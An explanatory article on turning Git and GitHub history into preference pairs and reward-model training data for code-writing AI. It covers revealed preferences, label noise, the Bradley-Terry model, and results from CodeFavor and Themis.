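# Version Control History as Preference Data for Training AI on Code

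## What a repository records and what training needs

Version control means keeping a dated record of every change to a set of files. Most software projects use a program called Git for this. The files and their record together make up a repository, and many projects publish theirs on a hosting site such as GitHub, the largest. Programmers use the record to see who changed a line and why, and to restore an earlier version when a change causes problems.

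Researchers also use these records to train AI systems that write code. Source files alone give such a system finished code to imitate. The record adds the decisions of maintainers, the people with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project. A maintainer may accept one proposal, send another back with objections, and undo a third weeks after accepting it. Version control holds an enormous number of these choices, from which researchers might infer what developers want. Preferences inferred from what people chose, rather than from what they said, are called revealed preferences.

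### From a crash report to a revert

Take an invented project with a Python function that computes the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

When the list is empty, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. A user reports this by opening an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. The site numbers it 41.

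A contributor takes the issue up and starts a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code alone for the time being. There the contributor edits the function and saves the result as a commit, with an author, a date and a message ("Fix crash on empty list"). Programmers usually think of a commit as a set of changes. Strictly, as Git's own glossary explains, Git stores states: each commit points to a snapshot of the files and to its parent, the commit before it. The diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, comes from comparing the two snapshots. For the function it looks like this:

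```diff
-def average(xs):
-    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
+def average(values):
+    if not values:
+        return 0
+    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The commit adds a guard that returns zero for an empty list. It also renames the variable `xs` to `values` and adds a test in another file to check that the function returns zero for an empty list.

Next the contributor opens a pull request, a proposal to add commits to the project, and writes "Fixes #41" in its description. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine such keywords, which link the pull request to the issue and close the issue once a maintainer accepts the change. The link is valuable for training data because it connects a request in plain language to the code that resolved it. However, the record of links is incomplete, because GitHub ignores the keyword when the pull request targets a branch other than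 the project's default, and a keyword in a commit message closes the issue without listing the pull request as linked.

On the pull request's page, other people can read the diff, see automated test results and comment on single lines. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer then submits one of three decisions: comment, approve or request changes. Anyone who can read the repository may review, so a request for changes can come from a maintainer or an outsider. In the example, a maintainer requests changes and writes next to `return 0`, "An empty list has no average. Please raise an exception instead." (An exception is an error that the calling code can catch and handle.) The contributor adds a second commit that replaces the line with `raise ValueError("empty list")` and changes the test to match. The maintainer then approves the change and merges it, adding it to the project's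 main code.

Two months later, the rename breaks somebody else's program, which passes the argument by its old name, as `average(xs=prices)`. A maintainer restores the name `xs` and leaves the guard and the test in place. This is a partial revert. A full revert is a commit that undoes all of an earlier commit, and the tools are built for that case. Git's revert command reverses whole commits, and GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes an option that opens a new pull request to reverse an entire merge. A maintainer who wants only the old name back will probably edit the file by hand, and the word "revert" may then appear nowhere in the record.

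### What Git keeps and what only the site keeps

Anyone can copy a public repository with Git and get every file with its revision history. The copy leaves out the discussion in issues, pull requests and reviews, which the hosting site stores in its own database. A researcher has to request this discussion through the site's API, an interface programs use to fetch data.

| Trace | In the example | Where it lives |
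|---|---|---|
| Commit and diff | The guard, the rename and the test | Git |
| Branch | The contributor's separate line of work | Git, though a commit does not name the branch on which its author made it |
| Merge | The maintainer accepts the change | Git in many cases; the status "merged" is on the site |
| Revert | The old variable name returns | Git |
| Pull request | The proposal and its outcome | The site |
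| Review comment | "Please raise an exception instead" | The site |
| Issue and its link | Crash report 41 | The site, with the number sometimes repeated in a commit message |

Joining a project's Git history to its GitHub records takes work. *PQC-Corpus* (2026), a dataset of the development histories of post-quantum cryptography projects, gets its commits from Git copies and its issues, pull requests, reviews and comments from GitHub's API. The API lists at most 250 commits per pull request and gives no error message when it omits the rest. For 23 pull requests that exceeded this cap, *PQC-Corpus* reconstructed the full list from Git, which added 23,075 links between pull requests and commits, or 28.5 percent of all such links in the dataset.

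The way a maintainer merges a pull request also affects what the main history keeps. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three methods. An ordinary merge keeps every commit and adds a merge commit. A rebase copies the commits one by one onto the main branch without adding a merge commit. A squash combines them into a single commit. If the maintainer in the example squashes, the main history contains one commit with the exception, the rename and the test. The version that returned zero, which the reviewer rejected, then remains only in the pull request on GitHub, if at all.

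Git users can also rewrite history more drastically. Bird, Rigby and colleagues (2009) warned in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* that a repository's owner can reorder, delete or combine commits before anyone else sees them, so a project's official history may differ from what its developers did. Some merges also leave no trace. If the main branch has not moved since the contributor began, Git advances it to the contributor's last commit without recording a merge. The researchers saw a benefit too, because developers who publish their own Git repositories expose false starts and experiments, and much of this unfinished work never reached the central repository under older systems. In February 2009 they counted 481 public developer copies of one project, the web framework Ruby on Rails.

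### Examples, preference pairs and rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers. Developers train language models in three main ways, each of which requires different information from a repository.

The simplest method is to learn from examples. The trainer shows the model an input, such as issue 41 and the old function, together with a target, such as the merged code, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the target. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) used 74 million commits in this way. They came from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), 10 forks (copies under another account), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The model received the commit message, the project's introductory file, its directory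 structure and the five most relevant files, and had to predict which files the commit changed and how. After duplicates were removed, the data came to about 100 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. This kind of training treats every target as correct, so a model that learns from the merged fix to `average` learns the rename along with the guard, even though the rename later broke someone's program.

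A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request, one marked as better. Training on the pair raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The version with the exception and the version that returns zero would make such a pair. It would teach the model that this reviewer did not want a silent zero, which the merged code alone does not show. Both versions must survive, and the mark must be right. Errors in the marks, such as a worse answer marked as better, are called label noise.

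The remaining method is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from running tests or from a reward model, a second model trained on preference pairs to score preferred outputs higher. In the example, the merged test expects an exception, so an attempt that returns zero would fail it. A reward based on this test therefore reflects the reviewer's opinion, though nothing in the test identifies it as an opinion.

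The Seed-Coder models went through all three kinds of training, but their commits were used for the prediction task in pretraining, the first and broadest stage. Later fine-tuning used synthetic examples that language models had generated and filtered. Preferences are harder to get from people. To compare two pieces of code, a paid annotator has to understand the request, read both versions closely and often run them, because two functions can look alike and differ only on an empty list. This requires trained programmers, and even they needed many minutes per comparison in the study that introduced CodeFavor, a method for training models to judge between pieces of code. Maintainers make similar judgements as part of their daily work, and anyone can look up the ones made on public projects.

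### Mining software repositories

The field of mining software repositories studies software development through the records projects leave behind. Since around 2000, its researchers have used these records to reconstruct how programs came about, predict which parts will contain bugs and study how developers work together. The field is older than language models that write code, and much of what its researchers learned about these records also applies to training.

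Much of this work starts from developers' descriptions of their own changes. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) surveys 97 papers, published between 2004 and May 2025, that used commit messages in work on fixing bugs. Most of the papers analysed bugs or tried to identify bug-fixing commits, usually by reading messages together with diffs, and few dealt with automated repair. The survey also found that messages often lack the information needed to understand the intent of a change. If a trainer uses the message as the request and the diff as the answer, the request will often lack that information too. For example, the message might be "Fix crash on empty list" when the diff also renames a variable.

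The field's large data sources, like the traces themselves, divide into Git history and review records. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, collects files and commits from hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab and from package collections such as Debian's. *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (Pietri, Spinellis and Zacchiroli, 2020) reports more than one billion unique commits, and *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) reports 2.7 billion, from 189 million sources. The archive preserves code that has since disappeared from GitHub, but it is strongest on Git history, and researchers who want review comments need another source.

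GH Archive has saved GitHub's public events, including new commits, issues and comments, in hourly files since 12 February 2011. Because it stores each event as it happens, it can preserve evidence of commits that a project later rewrites out of its history. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) points out that if a project rewrites its history before becoming public, the archive has only the cleaned version. In October 2025, GitHub removed commit summaries from the event feed that GH Archive relies on, along with several pull request fields and the field that gives a commenter's standing in the project (GitHub, 2025). All of this remains available through the main API, one request at a time. As a result of the change, Harness, a software vendor whose product read commits from the same feed, had to backfill missing commits from October 2025 to 5 January 2026.

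GHTorrent gathered data from GitHub's API into databases that researchers could query freely, and *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) judged it probably the most used dataset in the field. *An Introduction to Software Ecosystems* (2023) names several such collections that nobody maintains any longer, which makes older results hard to repeat on new data.

*The promises and perils of mining GitHub* (Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, 2014) found that most projects on the site, which then had over 10 million repositories, were personal and inactive. Some users treated GitHub as free storage or a place to host web pages. The same researchers later extended the work in *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*. A random sample of repositories therefore represents software development poorly, which is one reason trainers, including ByteDance's team, set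 thresholds for stars and activity.

They also found that almost 40 percent of pull requests did not appear as merged even though they had been. That figure is more than a decade old, and GitHub now marks a pull request as merged if its commits reach the main branch by another route. The problem persists, however, because Git identifies each commit by a code computed from its contents and ancestry. When a maintainer squashes or rewrites the commits on their own machine before adding them, these identifiers change. GitHub may then fail to match the new commits to the pull request, which can end up closed as if the maintainer had rejected it. Preference data that counts every such closure as a rejection would label accepted code as unwanted.

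The history of `average` raises a similar problem even when every record is complete. The merge accepted three changes at once, the review comment concerned a single line, and the partial revert was prompted by a program that neither the contributor nor the reviewer had in mind. Anyone training a model on such a history has to decide which of these records show what a person wanted, and how reliably.

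## When a code change counts as a choice between two versions

To use the decisions in the history of `average` as evidence of what people want, a researcher needs a rule for inferring preferences from actions. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy. Someone who could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea has revealed a preference for tea. Researchers can also ask people directly for their preferences, which are then called stated preferences. But as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out, people may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. Choices avoid these problems, but the observer has to know what else the person could have chosen, which is harder to work out in a repository than in a shop.

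### Choosing from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to interpret human behaviour as choice. They had robots in mind. Their model starts from the set of options the person chose from, and a "grounding function" then translates each option into the robot behaviour it would lead to. Each behaviour has a reward, a number for how much the person wants it. People usually pick options with high rewards, though not always. The probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × reward of c), so that

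P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / (the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the set)

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option almost every time. The robot learns from an observed choice by applying the formula in reverse, giving more credence to rewards that would make that choice likely.

What an act implies depends on the set of options the person had. In a comparison, the person sees two robot movements and picks one, so the set is explicit. In a correction, the person pushes the robot's arm, and the set consists of all the pushes they could have given. Switching the robot off is informative because the person could have done nothing instead. Pressing the button leaves the robot where it is, and doing nothing lets it finish what it was about to do, so a person who presses the button has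 ranked stopping above continuing. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set is implicit, the observer has to guess it and may guess wrong.

### The options behind a commit, a merge and a revert

The closest thing to a commit in their catalogue is improvement, in which a person replaces the robot's planned movement with a better one. The options are the original movement and the improved one. A revert resembles their off-switch case, in which a person stops the robot.

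| Trace | Option set | Choice in the example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Old code, new code | A guard that returns zero replaces a crash | Given issue 41, the contributor preferred the new version |
| Merge | Accept, refuse, wait for another version | The maintainer accepts the version with the exception | The maintainer preferred having this change now |
| Revert | Keep, undo | The name `xs` returns | After the breakage, the maintainer preferred the old name |

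The contributor's first commit shows a preference for a function that returns zero over one that crashes. It gives no evidence about versions nobody wrote. The contributor could have raised an exception or returned Python's "not a number" value, and may have thought of neither. Reading the commit as a choice of zero over an exception assumes the contributor considered an exception, which they probably didn't.

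Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts and the shopper notices only the expensive one with the flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that people like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, the damage depended on how the options the robot assumed differed from the ones the person actually had. Some mismatches did no harm on average. In the worst case, the person chose the best of a few poor options, but that choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences.

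A trainer who limits the set of options to the old and new code has some protection against this. The author had both versions at hand, since one was edited into the other, and the trainer ranks them in the wrong order only if the new version is actually worse. But the commit then supports only a weak conclusion, that the new version is better than one alternative, which may have been very bad.

This affects how to train on the commit. Imitation treats the new version as the right answer, whereas comparison treats it only as better than the old one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on edits that simulated users made to a language model's summaries and emails. "Strong" users revised a draft to meet all their wishes, while "weak" users attended to only some of them each time. The score was the amount of editing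 the trained model's output still needed, relative to its length, so lower is better. Training on weak users' edits to summaries gave 0.93 with imitation and 0.83 with comparison. Strong users' edits gave 0.54 with imitation and 1.08 with comparison, which was worse than the untrained model's 0.95. Combining the two objectives did much better on summaries, at 0.21 for strong users and 0.36 for weak ones. Most commits probably resemble the weak users' edits, since a programmer fixing one bug leaves the rest of the file as it was.

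The simulated users were correcting a draft that nobody had accepted, whereas a project has usually already accepted the old code that a commit replaces. It may have replaced that code only because its circumstances changed. The new code is therefore preferred relative to a request, in this case issue 41, and a trainer who drops the request from the data teaches the model that the old code was always worse.

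Besides merging or rejecting a change, a maintainer can wait for a better one. The reviewer who requested changes to the version that returned zero expected a better version soon, and it arrived. The request did not rank the crashing function above the version that returned zero. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar case in robot training, where people punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, even if it did fairly well. A maintainer who refuses a pull request is thus comparing it with something they hoped for, which may not appear in the record. Maintainers also cannot choose a pull request that nobody opened. Merge decisions are noisy for other reasons too, but these two problems would remain even if every maintainer judged perfectly.

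Jeon and colleagues observe that when people can respond in several ways, the way they pick is also informative, which they call meta-choice. In the revert, the maintainer restored `xs` by hand instead of undoing the whole merge, and that extra effort is evidence that the maintainer still wanted the guard. Without the manual edit, the only options would have been to keep or undo the entire change, as they are whenever a commit mixes several changes.

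Under the model, the evidence from a commit, an approval and a merge can be added together only if the three choices are independent once the rewards are known. Here they are not, because the maintainer had read the reviewer's opinion and the contributor wrote the second version to satisfy the reviewer.

### From choices to numbers

With only two options, the formula for P(c) becomes simpler. Dividing the top and bottom by the term for the new version leaves

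P(new chosen over old) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is β times the difference between the two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The model also cannot separate β from the rewards. A small gap judged carefully looks the same as a large gap judged carelessly.

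Suppose the true gap between the new and old versions is 2. People then choose the new version with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. An observer who sees people choose the new version 88 percent of the time can recover the gap by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), which is about 2. Reward models learn in roughly this way, but because a project usually decides on a given change only once, they have to pool many similar pairs.

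A person who edits code produces one of the two versions instead of picking between two finished ones, so edits might not follow this formula. Misra and colleagues show that they do under an assumption they call the balance equation. The assumption is roughly that the more people prefer version B to version A, the more often they edit A into B compared with B into A. If a team switched its formatting style back and forth, edits in both directions would be about equally common, and the inferred gap between the two styles would be close to zero.

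Now suppose 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, for example because a script misread which version the project kept. The new version appears to win in 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 of cases, or 0.73. The inferred gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.99, half the true value. Larger gaps shrink even more. A true gap of 4 appears as 1.32, and no gap can appear larger than 1.39, because the observed rate cannot exceed 80 percent. The flipped labels don't change the order of the versions, but they make a disastrous version hard to tell from a mediocre one.

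A trainer who knows the flip rate can undo the calculation by subtracting 0.2 from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.2, which gives 0.88 again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same correction for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At a flip rate of one half, the labels are pure noise and the correction would divide by zero.

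Label errors that depend on the content of the code do more harm than errors spread evenly across pairs. Suppose the overall flip rate is still 20 percent, but all the flips fall on the third of the pairs that concern error handling, perhaps because hurried maintainers accept whatever makes a crash go away. Then 60 percent of the labels in that third are wrong. The better version, which would win 88 percent of the time with correct labels, appears to win 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12 of the time, or 42 percent, and the inferred gap is −0.31. A model trained on these pairs learns to prefer bad error handling. Correcting for a uniform flip rate of 20 percent strengthens this preference because it makes the gap more negative.

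*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) measures both kinds of error in simulations where the true preference is a vector of feature weights. The vector's length represents how strong the preferences are, and its direction represents which features matter and whether they count for or against. When labels flipped at random, correcting for the flip rate cut DPO's relative error from 0.632 to 0.406. The correction improved the learned vector's length, but its direction stayed about 22 degrees from the true one. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was about 34 degrees with or without the correction. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model strongly contradicts, reduced the angle only to about 32 degrees.

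Random flips also do harm, even if in theory they leave the order of versions intact. In the first simulation, the angle was about 22 degrees, compared with 9 degrees with correct labels, because noisy labels carry less information and the data were limited. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. It won 45.9 percent of the time against the same model trained on clean labels when 10 percent of labels were flipped, and 34.5 percent when 30 percent were flipped, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. Their own method stayed above 50 percent throughout.

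*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair. Luo and colleagues point out that such a method is guaranteed to find the right answer only if its model of the flips is correct. They also prove a limit that applies to any method. An observer who knows the true gap sees one label and guesses whether it is faithful or reversed, having considered the two equally likely beforehand. The observer's best guess is wrong 12 percent of the time with a gap of 2, and 38 percent of the time with a gap of 0.5. Most decisions in a repository provide only one such label, so a trainer can more easily estimate how common errors are than identify which labels are wrong.

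A preference label can also be wrong without being flipped, when it marks one version as better though the two are about equally good. Many code changes are closer to ties. Renaming `xs` to `values` made the function neither much better nor much worse for its readers, but the commit still counts as a preference for `values`. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper about clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes, cautions against treating all such edits as correct answers and says that work on noisy preference pairs has modelled only flipped labels.

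### Good enough, in a hurry, or mistaken

Developers usually stop at a version that works instead of looking for the best possible one, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Jeon and colleagues argue that their formula already describes this behavior. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, the description that adds the fewest assumptions is exactly the formula with exp(β × reward), and a larger shortfall means a lower β. Satisficing also has little effect on the comparison between old and new code, because a developer who stops at the first acceptable version has still judged it better than the unacceptable one it replaced. It is a much bigger problem for imitation, which assumes that the developer's version was the best available.

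Deadlines fit the formula less well because haste probably biases developers towards short changes without tests, rather than only making their choices more random, which would lower β and shrink the gaps. The calculation for error handling showed the effect of this kind of systematic error.

A more basic difficulty is that behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. The contributor who returned zero may have wanted callers to receive a zero, or may have wanted callers to notice empty lists and failed to see that a zero would hide them. The commit is the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. More data cannot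 show which outcome the contributor wanted, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations also fails to rule out the absurd ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they did, which leaves no room for mistakes. For every sensible explanation, there is also one about equally simple in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it.

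They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. They do not think the situation is hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's goals and errors and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. Programmers share quite a few, such as that nobody wants a function to crash on ordinary input, and that a reviewer who writes "Please raise an exception instead" means it. The proof also applies to review comments, since writing a comment is behaviour too. But learning from comments requires assuming that reviewers are mostly sincere, which is much easier to accept than assuming that every committed line was intended.

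Another reply is to infer preferences from what has built up over time. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where someone has lived for a while and finds an unbroken vase in the middle, it can infer that the person took care to walk around it. Their algorithm considers how the person could have acted before the robot arrived and looks for the rewards that best explain the room's present state. In small simulated rooms, a robot using the algorithm avoided the vase without being told to.

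People have also arranged source code over time, and the algorithm's hardest step is easier there because Git stores much of the past that Shah and colleagues had to simulate. In one edit, a maintainer removed other code from `average` and left the guard in place. This gives some evidence about the guard, but a simple comparison of old and new code would miss it because that line did not change.

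The method's weaknesses also apply to code. In one of the simulated rooms, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so its survival was not evidence that the person wanted it intact, and the robot broke it. Code in a file that nobody opens likewise survives without anyone choosing to keep it. The results also depend on how long the algorithm assumes the person has been active. If it assumes 100 steps and there are only two apples in the basket, it infers that the person did not care much for apples. Similarly, a project's age in years can greatly overstate the attention its code has received. The inferred rewards also tend to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with most requests to change code. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extended the method to larger simulated environments and found that information from the state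 of the environment can reduce the need for human supervision but not fully replace it.

### Whose preference it is

The calculations so far assume one person with one set of wants. But in the example, the contributor wanted the crash to stop, the reviewer wanted empty lists to cause a visible error, and the owner of the other program wanted the argument to keep its name. If the contributor was paid, an employer may have cared mostly about the date. The owner of the other program made no decision in the repository, and their wish is in the record only because a maintainer acted on it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems have several stakeholders and that combining their preferences ethically is an open problem.

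Disagreement among maintainers can also look like noise. Suppose four in five maintainers prefer raising an exception to silently returning zero by a gap of 2, and the fifth prefers the zero by the same gap. In the pooled data, the exception wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 73 percent, of the time, the same figure that random flips produced. A trainer who sees only the pooled choices and corrects for a flip rate of 20 percent will recover a gap of 2 and discard the minority's sincere opinion as error.

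To tell a different preference from a random error, a trainer needs to know who made each choice. A maintainer who repeatedly chooses the silent zero has a different preference, whereas random errors would be spread across everyone. Shah and colleagues suggest treating an environment shaped by several people as the product of different goals and some shared constraints, such as not breaking vases. In software, not breaking other people's programs might be a shared constraint, while error handling can differ between projects. Repositories suit this analysis because their records usually name who made each choice.

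## Turning commits into preference pairs for reward models

The most direct way to turn a project's history into preference data is to take a file before and after a commit and label the later version as better. Any commit that edits an existing file yields such a pair, with no need to pay for labelling. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) justify this label by arguing that software develops towards improvement, so the code after a change is often better. Many of the labels could still be wrong, so most of the work is choosing which commits to use.

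### Early attempts

Researchers first used commits as examples for models to imitate. *OctoPack* (2023) introduced CommitPack, four terabytes of Git commits in 350 programming languages, with the commit messages serving as instructions. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the commit data researchers have gathered as noisy, because the messages are terse, people mix unrelated edits in one commit, and simple bots write many commits.

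Liu and colleagues turned commits into preference pairs to train their CodeFavor models, which pick the better of two pieces of code. In a procedure they call Commit-Instruct, a language model (Llama 3 70B) explains each commit and discards it if the change seems trivial or ambiguous. For the rest, it writes an instruction and names the criterion on which the new code is better, such as speed. It also rewrites both versions of the code to bring out the difference, so the CodeFavor models were not trained on the exact code that programmers committed. Llama discarded few commits, and 91.9 percent of the 22,469 Python commits became training pairs.

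They also made 41,595 pairs without using commits, by having a small model write a program and a larger one criticise and revise it. They then trained four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on each set, in two output formats. At picking the working program over a broken one, the models trained on commits were right 48.0 to 55.5 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The models trained on machine revisions were right 55.5 to 64.1 percent of the time, though they had twice as much data, which may explain part of the gap. On pairs that human developers had judged, the models trained on commits did slightly better, averaging 64.5 percent against 62.1 across the eight trained models. There were only 145 such pairs, so the difference is three or four pairs.

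### How well people judge pairs of code

These scores come from CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs that Liu and colleagues built. They also recruited 18 software developers and had three of them judge each pair. For most pairs, an automated check determined the right answer. For security, the check was a static analyser, which looks for known bad patterns in code without running it.

| What the pair tests | Pairs | Source of the right answer | Majority of three developers | Best model tested |
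|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Running tests | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 352 | Counting processor instructions | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 207 | Static analyser | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| Developers' taste | 145 | Agreement among the developers | – | 71.7% |

Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, or 23.4 minutes for all three. Their majority vote left between 15.1 and 40.3 percent of the pairs unsolved, depending on the criterion, though none of them reported low confidence. The developers beat every model at telling working code from broken code, but the best models were better at judging code speed and far better at judging security.

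The security score is low mostly because the developers called 73.9 percent of those pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half right. When they chose one of the two as more secure, they were right in roughly seven cases out of eight. If maintainers resemble these developers, their acceptance of a change is fair evidence that the code works and weak evidence that it is secure. Maintainers do have the advantage of knowing the project and being able to run its tests.

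The developers often had no shared preference. Liu and colleagues drew one pair of solutions for each of 309 programming tasks and asked the developers which one they would rather use. After removing pairs with ties or conflicting answers, the researchers had 145 left. The models in the table date from 2024, and much better ones have appeared since, but the human figures are less likely to have changed.

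### How Themis selects commits

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) applied the idea on a larger scale, training reward models on 354,010 pairs of code, of which 126,586 (36 percent) come from commits. The rest come mainly from programming contests, code search data, programs where language models had inserted bugs, and machine-written repairs of insecure code.

They searched a public copy of GitHub data for commits that changed exactly one existing file in openly licensed repositories. They skipped commits with messages such as "wip" (work in progress) and "yolo", and kept only repositories with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 issues. The single-file rule is a simple way to avoid commits with several purposes, but it also removes every fix committed with a test in another file. Both of the contributor's commits to `average` would fail the rule, because each also changed the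 test. In that history, only the later commit that restored the name `xs` might pass.

Next, Paul and colleagues used pull request records from GHTorrent to keep only commits that belonged to a merged pull request and that nobody had reverted. Somebody with authority in the project has therefore accepted each remaining change. Merges missing from GitHub's records do little harm here, because the worse version in each pair is always the old file. The dataset loses some commits, but accepted code doesn't appear as rejected.

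To sort the commits by what they improve, the researchers had language models propose search terms for five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. For example, "edge case" and "fix null" point to correctness, and "dead code" to readability. The researchers then trained a small classifier for each criterion on the commits that matched its terms, and used it to identify other commits with high confidence.

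Several language models reviewed the candidates. Each received the old file, the new file, the commit message and the criterion, and rated the change from 1 to 5. A 1 means the change didn't improve the code on that criterion or made it worse, and a 5 means it improved the code greatly with hardly any unrelated edits. The researchers used agreement among the models to discard commits with mixed or unclear purposes. *Themis-Git-Commits*, the project's description of its raw data, lists a further step in which language models vote between the two versions and their consensus becomes the preference label.

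A language model also wrote the instructions. It saw both versions and had to write a request that was equally likely to lead a programmer to either one, in a style such as a Stack Overflow question, a search query or a course assignment. This request replaces the one that prompted the change. If the fix to `average` had qualified, the instruction would have had to leave out the crash in issue 41, since any mention of empty lists would favour the new version. The criterion makes up for some of this loss, because the pair then records that the new file is better in correctness, not in every respect.

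The published pool contains about 28 million single-file commits. Paul and colleagues report that about 3 million came from merged pull requests, while the figure on the *Themis* project page is about 8 million. About one commit in 220 from the original pool became a training pair. Paul and colleagues do not report how many commits each step removed, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the reviewing models and how much from the limits on date, language and file length.

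All training commits date from before March 2019. The 8,866 pairs in the benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, come from other repositories and from commits dated June 2019 to January 2021. This separation prevents a reward model from scoring well by memorizing a project during preference training. Earlier exposure is still possible, because the reward models started from Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025 whose original training data may well have included these public files. Because the commits are so old, AI tools wrote little or none of the code, though rule-based bots may have written some.

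### The training loss

A Themis reward model reads a criterion, an instruction and a piece of code, and returns a single number, the score r. Training lowers the following quantity, the loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse) − λ × log p(better) + μ × (r_better + r_worse)²

The comparison term, −log σ(r_better − r_worse), comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). It shrinks as r_better increases relative to r_worse. It is 0.13 when the better version scores 2 points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the better version scores 2 points lower.

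The term with λ adds imitation, which Misra and colleagues also combined with comparison. In this term, p(better) is the probability that the model would write the better version, given the instruction and the criterion. Paul and colleagues include the term to keep the model from overfitting the preference data, and set λ to 0.25 in the main stage of training.

The term with μ keeps the scores centred on zero. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same comparison term as scores of 1 and −1, but with μ at 0.001, the μ term adds 0.48 to the loss for the first pair and nothing for the second. In the paper's formula, this term has the opposite sign, which would push scores away from zero. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the term as a regulariser and the project page calls it a penalty.

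The models trained with this loss in two stages, first on about 110,000 general pairs of text and code and then on the code preferences. The input included a single criterion in 65 percent of the examples, all the criteria in 20 percent, and none in 15 percent.

### Accuracy by criterion and size

Accuracy on the benchmark is the share of pairs in which the better version gets the higher score. The table compares three of the six Themis models with Athene-RM-70B, the strongest existing model overall, and Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the strongest existing one of its size. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last column shows how much of the benchmark came from the same commit selection as the training data, calculated from Paul and colleagues' counts for each source.

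| Criterion | Themis 0.6B | Themis 8B | Themis 32B | Athene 70B | Skywork 8B | Pairs from the same selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 77.0% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 17% |
| Speed | 80.0% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 18% |
| Memory use | 86.9% | 92.0% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 71.6% | 87% |
| Readability | 78.8% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 91% |
| Security | 87.7% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 78% |
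| All pairs | 79.3% | 89.8% | 91.8% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 39% |

Themis 0.6B comes within two points of Athene, which is more than a hundred times larger. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters adds 9.1 points, and going from 4 to 32 billion adds only 3.4 more. The existing models do fairly well on correctness but fall far behind on the other criteria, where some score close to chance.

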